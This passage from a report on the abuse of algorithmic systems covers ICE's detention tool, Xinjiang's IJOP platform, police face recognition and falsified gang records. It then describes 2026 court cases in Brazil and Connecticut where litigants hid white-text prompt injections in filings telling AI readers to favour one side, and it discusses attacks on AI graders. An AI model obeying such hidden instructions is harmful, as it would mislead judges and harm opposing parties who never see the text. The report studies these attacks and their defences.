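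The settlement didn't lead to more releases. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for 0.4%, Newsday reported. Biden was president for most of that period, so the practice outlasted the administration that had removed the release recommendation. In August 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered it to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by one day for every day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

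### What ICE uses now

ICE offices nationwide were still using the tool in March 2022, according to The Bronx Defenders. It is unclear whether they still use it in late 2026. The tool may no longer matter for many detainees, because ICE adopted a policy in 2025 under which their detention does not depend on a risk assessment. In a memo described in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*, ICE told staff that people it classed as "applicants for admission" must stay in detention. ICE could release them only through a separate power called parole, and they could not ask an immigration judge for bond.

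The policy covered many people who had lived in the United States for years. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in New York rejected it, calling it the "broadest mass-detention-without-bond mandate in our Nation's history" (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). Other appeals courts had ruled differently, and Dinan (2026) reported in *Appeals court rules against ICE's expansive detention policy* that the conflict could lead to a Supreme Court case.

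### Abuse, or policy carried out through software?

In 2018 ICE told the news site Quartz that it had removed the release recommendation to comply with the president's executive order on border security, which called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing some immigrants while their cases proceed. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that an ICE spokesman, Matthew Bourke, said deportation officers always made the final decision. Bourke also said that the tool could still recommend bond, but in the New York data it had not done so in any of the 11,185 cases since February 13, 2015.

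ICE's position has some merit. An elected president had announced the aim openly, and agencies may change their priorities. Under the law, the government "may" release people in this group, which gives officers wide discretion. The Supreme Court has also held that a duty to consider people individually doesn't always rule out reasonable presumptions and general rules. ICE could argue that the tool's default to detention was such a presumption, since officers could depart from it.

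But that argument works only if officers actually considered each person. If the law had allowed ICE to detain everyone in this group automatically, removing the release recommendation would have simply carried out a lawful policy. The government didn't dispute in court that the law required an individual decision. It also acknowledged that a no-release policy would be unlawful, at least unless ICE first adopted it through a formal process with public comment. The New York figures made it hard to believe that officers were still exercising judgment.

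The software change alone doesn't settle whether ICE broke the law, because officers could still have released people after a proper review. Hellerstein inferred the policy mainly from the office's decisions, and he based the injunction on immigration and administrative law. The injunction didn't depend on the broader argument made by Evans and Koulish. They argue that the tool recommended unconstitutional detention for hundreds of thousands of people, because its ratings no longer measured danger or flight risk.

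Secrecy is another reason to treat this as more than ordinary policy. An agency that changes course normally has to say so and explain why. ICE removed the release recommendation about a year before confirming the change to reporters, and the tool kept producing what was labeled a risk assessment. Hausman concludes that changing an algorithm's recommendations can change policy without the public knowing, and suggests that agencies should make such changes openly. Detainees could not have known that the tool had no way to recommend release, and the pattern became visible only when outsiders put thousands of cases together.

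On balance, this was a deliberate change that led ICE to detain more people, and in New York it accompanied a practice that a judge found probably unlawful. It fits this report's definition of abuse if the purpose was to detain people whom an honest assessment would have released. The evidence for that purpose is strong but not conclusive, since ICE says it was carrying out a lawful order. It was a blanket change, and nothing suggests that ICE used the tool to single out a particular person.

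### What carries over to other systems

The method would work just as well on a machine-learning system. An operator could change the rule applied to the model's scores, and tests of its accuracy would show nothing unusual.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to criminal bail. ICE officers answer to the agency that altered the tool, and their supervisors could reverse a release. Judges who set criminal bail are independent and reject recommendations to detain much more often. In one set of criminal cases that Hausman cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. But he also cites research by Albright, which found that changes to an algorithm's recommendations can have large effects on criminal bail decisions. Judges' independence therefore probably weakens the influence of an altered recommendation without removing it.

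## Police systems used against chosen people and groups

The change to ICE's detention tool applied to everyone its officers assessed. Police elsewhere have used software to single people out, including Muslims in western China and a man who protested alone on the Moscow metro. In most of the documented cases nobody tampered with the software, because it already did what the police wanted. The evidence comes mainly from leaked files, lawsuits and one police app that researchers reverse-engineered.

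### The Xinjiang platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. The authorities there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data about residents and sends officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. The data comes from sources including security cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the identifying codes of nearby phones. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the system, using procurement notices that the regional police had posted since August 2016.

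In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that one menu in the app listed 36 types of person who needed special attention. Some types were defined by religious activity, such as going on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission or collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others were defined by things anyone might do, such as no longer using a smartphone, seldom using the front door or using an abnormal amount of electricity. Officials also had to record whether a person used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and Viber.

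When the platform detected something irregular, such as a driver who wasn't the car's registered owner, it sent an official an "investigative mission". The official visited the person or their relatives, asked a set list of questions and sometimes searched a phone. The official then recorded on a form whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. The app also scored officials on how well they completed these tasks.

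A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them new phones came with WhatsApp in the foreign country where he lived, and she sent a receipt for the phone as proof. Soon afterwards, the authorities took him to a political education camp.

The researchers had no password and didn't connect to the platform's servers, so they could see what officials had to ask but not how the central system chose its targets. Much of it seemed to consist of simple if-then rules, but they couldn't tell whether it also used more advanced methods. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked files about the platform for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, described it as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgment. The code, at least in the November 2017 version, fits the description of simple rules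 better.

### What happened to the people it flagged

The leaked files, which ICIJ published in 2019 as the China Cables, include four secret bulletins on the platform's use. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The table shows what officials did with them.

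| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared, so any such people could only be among the 419. Excluding those 419 and the people they couldn't detain, officials detained 89% and put the others under surveillance. The Irish Times' *China Cables* similarly concludes that officials judged almost everyone flagged to be worth detaining. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the prefectures' figures in the English translation add up to 200 more than the stated total.

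The bulletin told local officials to match the treatment to the weight of a person's "tags", and said that belonging to a group could raise someone's risk level. Some people faced different rules. A government employee with no problem under the regulations could write a guarantee, and a student could be let off with criticism and guidance. Officials also had to enter people they considered unreliable into the platform, so an official's suspicion could become data for later warnings.

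A second leak, a spreadsheet naming more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture, gives reasons for individual detentions. Radio Free Asia received it from an anonymous source and passed it to Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch (2020) showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who identified 18 close relatives on it. The organisation also called a foreign phone number in the file and reached the sister of "Ms. T", a detainee. The platform had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from that number in March 2017.

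Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the Aksu detentions. They didn't accuse any of these people of committing, supporting or plotting violence, and had listed about four in five of them because of something a relative had done. They detained others for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones or being born after the 1980s.

Police also detained people whom the platform hadn't selected. An official who worked with it told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that arrest quotas had led officials to pick people almost at random, including drunkards and "people who are lazy", and accuse them of extremism. The official said that officials later rarely marked anyone as suspicious, because they had too many checks to do and no longer did them seriously. If the system lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in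 his fields and accepted a yes. This carelessness may have spared some people, although the checks had spared almost nobody in the week of the 2017 bulletin.

### China's justification, and what the platform added

China called the leaked files "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said the camps were vocational training centres set up to prevent terrorism, and that there had been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang for three years. Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating Chinese government documents, told ICIJ that the files matched the official templates for classified papers in every respect.

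Rioters killed nearly 200 people in Ürümqi, the regional capital, in 2009, and from 2013 a series of attacks killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. A lack of attacks after 2016 is poor evidence that the platform worked, because the authorities also detained hundreds of thousands of people and restricted movement in the same years, and they tightly control information about violence in the region. Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the app flagged as suspicious had no clear connection to terrorism.

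China watched its citizens closely through workplaces, residence permits and secret political files long before it had such software. Under Mao, police could detain anyone who left the place where they were registered. Human Rights Watch argues that the new system restores much of that control but applies it in degrees, so that some people can't leave their district while others travel freely to work. The system produced 24,412 names in a week from phone records, electricity meters and checkpoints, which a clerk with paper files could hardly have done.

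The software also made the selection look neutral, because most of the app's criteria don't mention religion or ethnicity and the platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. Yet Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur, although a fifth of the area's residents are not. If flags and detentions had fallen evenly across the population, about 400 people on the list would not have been Uyghur.

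### Evidence since 2020

The Intercept (2021) analysed a leaked police database from Ürümqi and found evidence that the police surveillance system received biometric data from a public health programme. Police in the city still gathered huge amounts of information from neighbourhood informants, so the software both relied on older methods and added to them.

Officials in Turpan have also used the platform to select politically reliable people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China. The company that built the platform built another for the city of Yinchuan in Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. That contract was worth about $43 million. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish how police in Yinchuan use the system.

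More recent research has examined who buys and supplies China's surveillance systems. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found the same surveillance architecture in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The study draws on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). An Associated Press investigation, described in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), traced part of the country's system to American suppliers. Purchase records are hard to dismiss as the claims of exiles or campaigners, but they don't show whom police arrested as a result.

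Journalists have become targets of the same kind of record-keeping. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, reports that a security researcher found an unsecured dashboard for tracking foreigners in China. He opened a tab of journalists' files expecting invented test data, but found a database of almost every foreign journalist. Nobody has yet linked the dashboard to a particular arrest or expulsion.

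It is unclear whether the IJOP still selects people for detention in late 2026. China has closed some of the camps but keeps an extensive system of prisons and other detention, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Campaign for Uyghurs' *New Research Exposes China's Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy* (2026).

### A protester on the Moscow metro

On August 23, 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking protest rules. The figure held a banner with a complaint about the charge. Police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them identified him, but within two days the police had his name and address. On August 30 they arrested him in a metro station.

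A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. People in Russia may demonstrate alone without telling the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

Glukhin said officers had told him that the metro's face recognition cameras had picked him out. He couldn't prove it, because Russian law didn't require police to record their use of the technology. The police report mentioned only "operational-search activities". When the European Court of Human Rights asked the Russian government about face recognition, the government didn't address the question. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court concluded that police had used the technology both to identify Glukhin and to find him. It relied on how quickly police had identified him, the absence of any other explanation, and the government's reference to a decree about cameras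 that detect "target persons".

The evidence that police used facial recognition to identify Glukhin is stronger than the evidence that they used it to arrest him. They knew his address and, by his account, had visited it an hour earlier, so they might have found him without live cameras. Russia also said that his name was not on any list of wanted people. But the government could have produced a record or at least denied his account, and it did neither, so the Court had good reason to accept what he said.

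The Court unanimously found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages plus his legal costs. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights. Russia had argued that Glukhin committed an offence and the police acted lawfully. The judges accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. But they objected to the use of face recognition against a peaceful man who had obstructed nobody, under a law that allowed it for any offence, however minor. They didn't rule out its use by police in general, as Cocito (2024) explains in *Glukhin v. Russia*.

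In this case the face match was correct, and a more accurate system would have helped the police even more. Officers have always been able to arrest protesters on the spot, but face recognition also lets them make arrests later, from a picture somebody else has posted. According to a report on Russian protest cases that the Court quotes, such delays let police influence when hearings take place, and so build a case for "repeated" violations, the charge Kotov faced. The report also notes that police don't use the technology widely against jaywalkers or fare-dodgers, which suggests they mainly want to catch opponents of the government. Moscow had live face recognition on more than 3,000 cameras in 2017 and on all of its roughly 175,000 by September 2020.

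### The Pasco County list

In 2003, China's police ministry adopted "intelligence-led policing", which British police had pioneered in the 1990s. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used the same name for a programme in which simple software listed "prolific offenders", many of them children, whom deputies then visited at home. The office also kept a list of "at-risk" pupils. A child could be put on that list for one D grade in a semester, three absences in a quarter or being the victim of certain crimes, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*.

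The Tampa Bay Times found that deputies had checked on listed people more than 12,500 times, according to Brewminate. If a family didn't cooperate, deputies wrote tickets for long grass or missing house numbers. Darlene Deegan's son, who was addicted to opioids, was on the list. Deputies came to her house repeatedly for three years to ask where he was, and she accumulated $3,000 in fines, according to Reason (2024).

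A former deputy said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", according to the Institute for Justice (2021), a law firm that sued the sheriff on behalf of Deegan and three other residents. The sheriff's office dismissed such accounts as false reports by former staff it had disciplined. But Reason reports that body-camera footage obtained by the Tampa Bay Times supported the residents and the former deputies. This is therefore one of the clearest cases of deliberate abuse, although nobody has shown that anyone falsified the list.

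The case ended in December 2024, just before trial. The sheriff admitted that the programme had led to repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume it, according to Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*. The office also paid the plaintiffs $105,000. It said in a statement that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" and pointed out that a court had found its written policies constitutional, according to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. That finding is compatible with the admission, since deputies can use a lawful written policy to harass people.

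In 2022 a spokeswoman said the programme connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime. A fall in crime in one county isn't enough to show that the programme caused it without a comparison with similar places that had no programme of this kind. Even if the programme did reduce crime, that wouldn't explain why deputies needed to check whether Deegan complied with minor housing codes.

The list gave deputies a standing reason to return to these families' houses when nobody had reported a crime. Calling a child "at-risk" made a visit sound like prevention, even when a D grade alone would have seemed an absurd reason for it. Deputies could have harassed the families without a computer, and the calculation was simple enough to do by hand.

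### Falsified gang records in Los Angeles

When Los Angeles police stop someone in the street, they can record on an interview card that the person admits to being in a gang. Information from these cards went into CalGang, a database shared by police across California. In January 2020 it emerged that the database contained a teenager with no gang connections. The department began investigating about two dozen officers, and prosecutors charged six of them that year.

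The main evidence came from the officers' body cameras. Prosecutors said cards recorded people admitting that they belonged to a gang when the videos showed them denying it or officers never asking. They accused Braxton Shaw of falsifying 43 cards, Michael Coblentz of seven and Nicolas Martinez of two, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022).

Most of the prosecutions failed. A judge dismissed the charges against three officers in February 2022 and later declared them factually innocent. An appeals court reversed that declaration because the officers had not "fully dispel[led] all suspicion" about their intentions, but it left the dismissals in place, MyNewsLA reports. Prosecutors dropped the cases against Coblentz and Martinez after receiving additional evidence. The appeals judges criticised the department's "poorly drafted and administered policy" and agreed with the trial judge that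 senior figures had escaped similar scrutiny.

Los Angeles police officer Braxton Shaw pleaded no contest in July 2024 to six felony counts of filing a false police report. Some of the false information on his cards had put people into the state database, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Los Angeles Police Officer Braxton Shaw Pleads No Contest* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024) reports that the original charges could have led to decades in prison. Shaw received two years' probation and 250 hours of community service, and gave up his police certification, according to MyNewsLA.

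One officer's conviction covers six false reports, but the larger number of disputed cards are not proven fraud. A vague policy is also a possible innocent explanation for a false entry, as the dismissed cases illustrate. Without the videos, there might have been no case even against Shaw, because it would have been his word against that of someone he had called a gang member.

In December 2020 a judge dismissed 15 criminal cases involving some of the six charged officers and vacated the convictions in nine of them (Los Angeles Times, *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal*, 2020). California's attorney general also barred police statewide from using the thousands of CalGang records that Los Angeles officers had entered (Los Angeles Times, 2022). The ban protected people whose records were false, but it also kept police from using any accurate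 information in the other records.

CalGang is a database and makes no predictions, but it let one officer's false note reach police in other cities, who would see a gang label without the video that contradicted it. A risk score or patrol-planning model that used such labels would add another step between the officer's lie and the person who acted on it.

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing tools while under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal policing. It found that data from a period of unlawful policing in Chicago had gone directly into the city's system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information about the tools was public to tell whether the same had happened. The study traced records and court findings and did not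 measure how much the bad data changed any prediction.

Their term "dirty data" covers deliberate falsehoods as well as records that reflect ordinary prejudice. An abuser with one target might need only a single false card, which could be decisive when the model scores the person named on it, even though a few dozen would probably make little difference to a model trained on hundreds of thousands of records.

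### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Wrongful arrests that follow mistaken face matches are a useful comparison, because they appear to be unintended. In June 2026, CBS News counted more than a dozen such cases in the US. That is a minimum, because the count can include only arrests that became public. It also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody publishes how many arrests face matches lead to.

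Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman police jailed over a facial recognition match in North Dakota, was looking after four young children when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In Florida, a man sued several police agencies over another match in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

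Face recognition widens the range of people whom police can mistakenly suspect. A witness usually names somebody with some connection to the place or the victim, while a search of a large photograph collection can find a lookalike in another state. The result also seems to the officer to come from an impartial source.

A detective with a grudge could run a blurred image through the software, pick his enemy from the list of candidates and make no further enquiries. His file would look much like that of a careless detective who trusted the first name on the list, so a police force that tolerates unverified matches would have trouble noticing the abuse. Nothing published about these lawsuits suggests that this happened.

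Prosecutors dropped the Kentucky charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. A requirement to check this before the arrest would have exposed an honest mistake and forced a dishonest detective to falsify more evidence. ID Tech reports that the judge in Osorio's lawsuit refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects US officials from many claims for damages. If that ruling stands, officers who skip the check may be personally liable, whatever their motive.

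## Reported attacks by litigants and hackers

The police and immigration officers in these cases worked for the bodies that ran the software, but litigants and hackers have to reach it from outside. A litigant's easiest route is a document that the court must accept. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States caught people hiding instructions to AI in their filings, a form of prompt injection.

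The trick works because most AI systems extract the characters stored in a file rather than viewing the page as a picture, as Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. The colour and size of the type make little difference, so a language model can read white words on a white page that a judge can't see. Massicano (2026), in *O comando escondido no PDF e a lição que o Supremo deixou*, compares this to handing a judge a letter with an invisible note on the back, addressed to the assistant who will summarise it.

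### The labour court in Parauapebas

Brazil's first publicly known penalty came on May 12, 2026, in an employment dispute in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. A worker was claiming about R$842,500, including severance pay, overtime and extra pay for dangerous work. His lawyers' opening petition contained a line of white text telling AI systems to answer the claim superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other instructions they received.

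The defendant is the one who answers a claim, so the wording suggests the lawyers were targeting the other side's AI more than the court's. If the employer's lawyer had asked a chatbot to draft a defence, the hidden line might have weakened it. But the employer never responded, and the judge granted part of the claim.

The judge fined the two lawyers about R$84,250, or 10% of the amount claimed. The judge set the fine at half the legal maximum partly because the text had done no actual harm. In the judge's view, the offence was complete when the lawyers filed the document, even if no AI read it. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to punish lawyers, but the judge held that this protection doesn't cover sabotaging the court.

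According to *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026), the lawyers publicly disagreed with the fine and said they had meant to protect their client from AI. That explanation is hard to reconcile with what they wrote, because a lawyer who fears that software will misread a claim might ask it to read carefully but has no reason to ask it for a poor defence.

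Accounts differ on how the text was found. CNJ (2026), a technical note from the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, reports that Galileu, an AI tool used in the labour courts, detected the hidden text, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. The judge then checked it. Sagin describes a judge who noticed oddities in the document and changed the colour of the type to reveal the words. The two accounts are compatible if the judge did this after the alert. The council relied on an announcement by the regional labour court itself, so its version is probably more reliable on this point.

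### Dozens more filings

Other cases emerged within weeks. In São Paulo, a judge demanded an explanation from a lawyer whose petition against a bank contained text instructing any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief. The lawyer had filed the petition in 2025, but the court didn't notice the text until May 2026. The lawyer's firm told Tavares that many people worked on its documents and that it was investigating where the text came from.

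In Ibirité, in the state of Minas Gerais, lawyers for the opposing bank found a hidden instruction to favour the plaintiff in any summary, repeated across the 20 pages of an appeal. They reported it to the court, and the judge fined the lawyer responsible for it R$8,100.

A filing in a murder case also contained a hidden request that any AI reading it interpret it in a way that accepted the defence's arguments, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). The matter went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba state bar. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the Rondônia state bar suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands before the court had formally notified the bar.

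The largest number of filings with hidden commands comes from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional questions of federal law. It opened an internal investigation on May 20. By August it was using its AI systems to look for hidden commands (STJ, *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia*, 2026). By November 11 it had found them in at least 40 filings (Bonin, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, 2026). Justice Luis Felipe Salomão said that all the systems the court uses day to day have barriers against this kind of fraud.

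RedeTV! also reports that on November 1 the television programme *Fantástico* put the number of cases identified by Brazilian courts at 83. The count covers state courts, the Superior Court and the Supreme Federal Court, so it probably overlaps with the 40.

Neither number measures how common the practice is, because nobody has published how many filings the courts checked. A court that searches its files will also report more cases than one that waits for somebody to notice. Many past filings could still be checked. Sagin writes that in 2023 a national repository held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents as plain text, a format in which words can't be hidden by their colour.

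### The Supreme Federal Court

Brazil's constitutional court had its first case of hidden text in a filing in September 2026. A lawyer was defending a Black public servant who had been appointed through a racial quota but lost the post when a lower court found an error in the order of appointments. One of the filings contained two identical hidden passages, totaling more than 400 words, that argued for the appeal and suggested how it should be decided, according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*.

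The court detected the passages with a tool its technology department had built to identify malicious interference, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). The lawyer admitted to the tactic, which he said his client knew nothing about. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts hadn't examined his argument. Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Zanin said that he doesn't use AI to analyse cases, so the passages could hardly have influenced his vote.

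On September 30, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 over hidden text in a filing. The lawyer represented a man accused over the attacks of January 8, 2023, when rioters invaded Brazil's Congress, presidential palace and Supreme Court. The text, in small type at the top of the filing, was an instruction for AI to refuse commands. It included no request for a ruling in anyone's favour, so at most it might have stopped a tool from working on the document.

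The lawyer denied inserting the text, saying that a colleague had written the document and he had only filed it (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). He has appealed. His explanation is plausible, since lawyers often share work and hidden text can be copied unnoticed between documents. It is much harder for a court to prove who inserted hidden text than to prove that a file contains it.

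In the same decision, Moraes ordered the client to comply immediately with an agreement he had made with prosecutors. A judge's reaction to white text in a lawyer's filing may affect a client who had little chance of spotting it.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. In late July 2026, Elliott filed documents with instructions to AI in tiny white type. The instructions told any model reading the filing to agree with it and to treat a court clerk's earlier ruling against Elliott as an error that needed correcting.

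The hidden text was found without software. The pages seemed to have more white space than Elliott's other filings, and a closer look revealed the text. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court with the discovery, while Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed the gaps while reading on paper.

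Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on any ruling. Spader punished the attempt anyway. He compared it to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the court without the other side's knowledge. American courts forbid this because the other side can't answer an argument it hasn't seen. He also asked readers of his decision to imagine a party using an automated agent to secretly contact a juror during a trial.

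The comparison shows why the attempt was wrong even though it failed, but it understates the danger, because a juror who receives a secret message can recognise it as improper and report it. A language model may follow the message, and the judge who reads the model's summary may never learn that there was one.

Elliott said the text was an "audit" of the court. Some earlier rulings had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and Elliott wanted to know whether anyone was reading the filings. In an email to 404 Media, Elliott argued that either the court had no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or it had one and the audit would reveal it.

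Elliott left out the possibility that an AI would follow the instruction and nobody would notice. If that had happened, Elliott would have won a ruling without the defendant knowing why. Spader also pointed out that Elliott could have raised the question of AI in visible text, and he treated the decision to hide the message as evidence of a bad purpose. Elliott strengthened that argument by hiding more text after the court had warned against it, including a joke filed on the morning of the hearing.

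Spader let the lawsuit continue but required Elliott to file everything on paper instead of electronically. Elliott objects that faint grey type could still be captured when a clerk scans the page. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's reasoning that the restriction was the narrowest measure that would reliably work. The law firm Alston & Bird says the decision appears to be the first US sanction of a litigant for trying to manipulate a court's AI.

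Connecticut had adopted rules on AI in court filings that same year, but they deal with unreliable output, such as invented cases. Spader wrote that hardly anyone had imagined this kind of tampering with the input when the court wrote the rules. He relied instead on the general duty to be honest with the court and cited the Parauapebas ruling as an example from abroad.

He had used Google's Gemini to translate that ruling from Portuguese. According to Sagin, the ruling quotes the hidden instruction, so Gemini would have processed it too. Nothing suggests that the instruction affected the translation, but even a court that doesn't use AI on its filings may put text written by other people into a language model.

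### Who noticed, and what they missed

The table shows who found the hidden text in six of these cases.

| Court | What the text asked for | Who noticed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas labour court | A weak answer to the claim | The court's AI tool, then the judge | Fine of about R$84,250 |
| São Paulo state court | Free legal aid and urgent relief | The court, using its AI tools | Lawyer told to explain |
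| Ibirité, Minas Gerais | Summaries favouring the plaintiff | The opposing side's lawyers | Fine of R$8,100 |
| Supreme Federal Court, quota case | A successful appeal | The court's detection tool | Two votes for a fine of R$3,242 |
| Supreme Federal Court, January 8 case | Refusal of commands | The court's technical staff | Fine of R$5,000, under appeal |
| Connecticut Superior Court | Agreement with the filing | A person who saw odd white space | Paper filing only |

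The table includes only attacks that were detected, and most of them were crude. Elliott's text left visible gaps, and the Ibirité lawyer repeated an instruction on every page. A more careful litigant would be less likely to be caught, and the only trace of a successful attack might be a favourable ruling that looked like any other.

The São Paulo petition is the most worrying of the six, because the text went unnoticed for months in a court that uses AI. It is unclear whether any software acted on it. An applicant for free legal aid may well deserve it, so even a judge who later reviewed a decision to grant it might see nothing strange.

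Sagin warned lawyers in May 2026 against assuming that court systems filter out hidden text. He wrote that, judging by public documents, most relied on people to review the AI's output. His account seems to conflict with the reports about Galileu and with Salomão's assurance. Practice may have differed from court to court, and some courts have improved their defences since May.

### How much a hidden instruction can achieve

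404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case, and it ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. The ruling is better evidence that the injection failed than the reply is, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. However, this was a single test of one clumsy instruction. Hidden text succeeded far more often in experiments on medical chatbots, although those tests used older models.

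Bush and Gray explain that the problem persists because nothing in a language model's design reliably marks an outside document as material to read rather than instructions to follow. Sagin agrees that newer models resist simple injections better, but adds that none is immune.

Researchers have also attacked models used as graders, such as those that score answers to a question or choose the better of two. In laboratory tests, adding a short phrase to an answer has raised its score without improving the answer. Like judges, graders compare submissions and reach a verdict, but these results apply only partly to courts.

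Unlike a researcher, who can try hundreds of phrases on the same grader and see how the score changes, a litigant usually has one filing, may not know which model the court uses, and never sees the summary it produces. The grader's score is often final, whereas a judge can read the original document. The opposing side also receives a copy of the file and has good reason to examine it, as the bank's lawyers did in Ibirité.

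Some uses of AI in courts offer less protection against hidden instructions. The National Council of Justice lists sorting, summarising and prioritising cases among the tasks that hidden text could corrupt. A judge who reads a draft ruling knows what the AI proposed. But if an instruction moves a case down the queue, or leads a summary to omit the opponent's best argument, the judge may see nothing to disagree with. CIJMG (2026), a technical note from the courts of Minas Gerais, similarly says that drafts could reach the judge with conclusions that the judge would not have drawn from the case itself.

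The council doesn't consider human review sufficient. It says in its note that judges and staff also need the technical means to identify, isolate and document an attempt at manipulation. This fits the experiments on human reviewers, who often accepted wrong advice when nothing prompted them to doubt it.

### Documents written to mislead the other side

*Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, by Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, describes generative AI as part of the everyday work of both lawyers and courts in Brazil. A litigant can therefore use hidden text to mislead the opposing lawyer's AI instead of fooling the judge, and the Parauapebas lawyers seem to have chosen this easier target.

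Spader warned that an opponent's evidence, a witness statement or an expert report could carry hidden instructions. In a hypothetical example, a prosecutor's office gives a public defender 5,000 pages a week before trial, and the defender uses AI to find the important ones. A hidden instruction could make the software leave out the page that helps the defendant. The judge would never see the AI's summary, and the defendant would not know it existed. Such an attack would harm a chosen person without touching any system that the court runs.

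An outsider may also be able to put a document into someone else's file. Bush and Gray describe how this could happen at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where anyone may submit earlier publications that bear on a competitor's application. Patent examiners have used an AI search tool since 2022, and the competitor's own lawyers may use AI to read the submissions. A rival who wants the patent to be narrow has a motive to hide instructions for the AI in a submission. Bush and Gray present this as a risk, not as something that has happened.

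Medical records have the same weakness. A hospital receives letters, test results and files from other clinics, and a model that summarises a patient's history will read them all. Anyone who can send the hospital a document under a patient's name can therefore control some of the text the model reads.

### Break-ins

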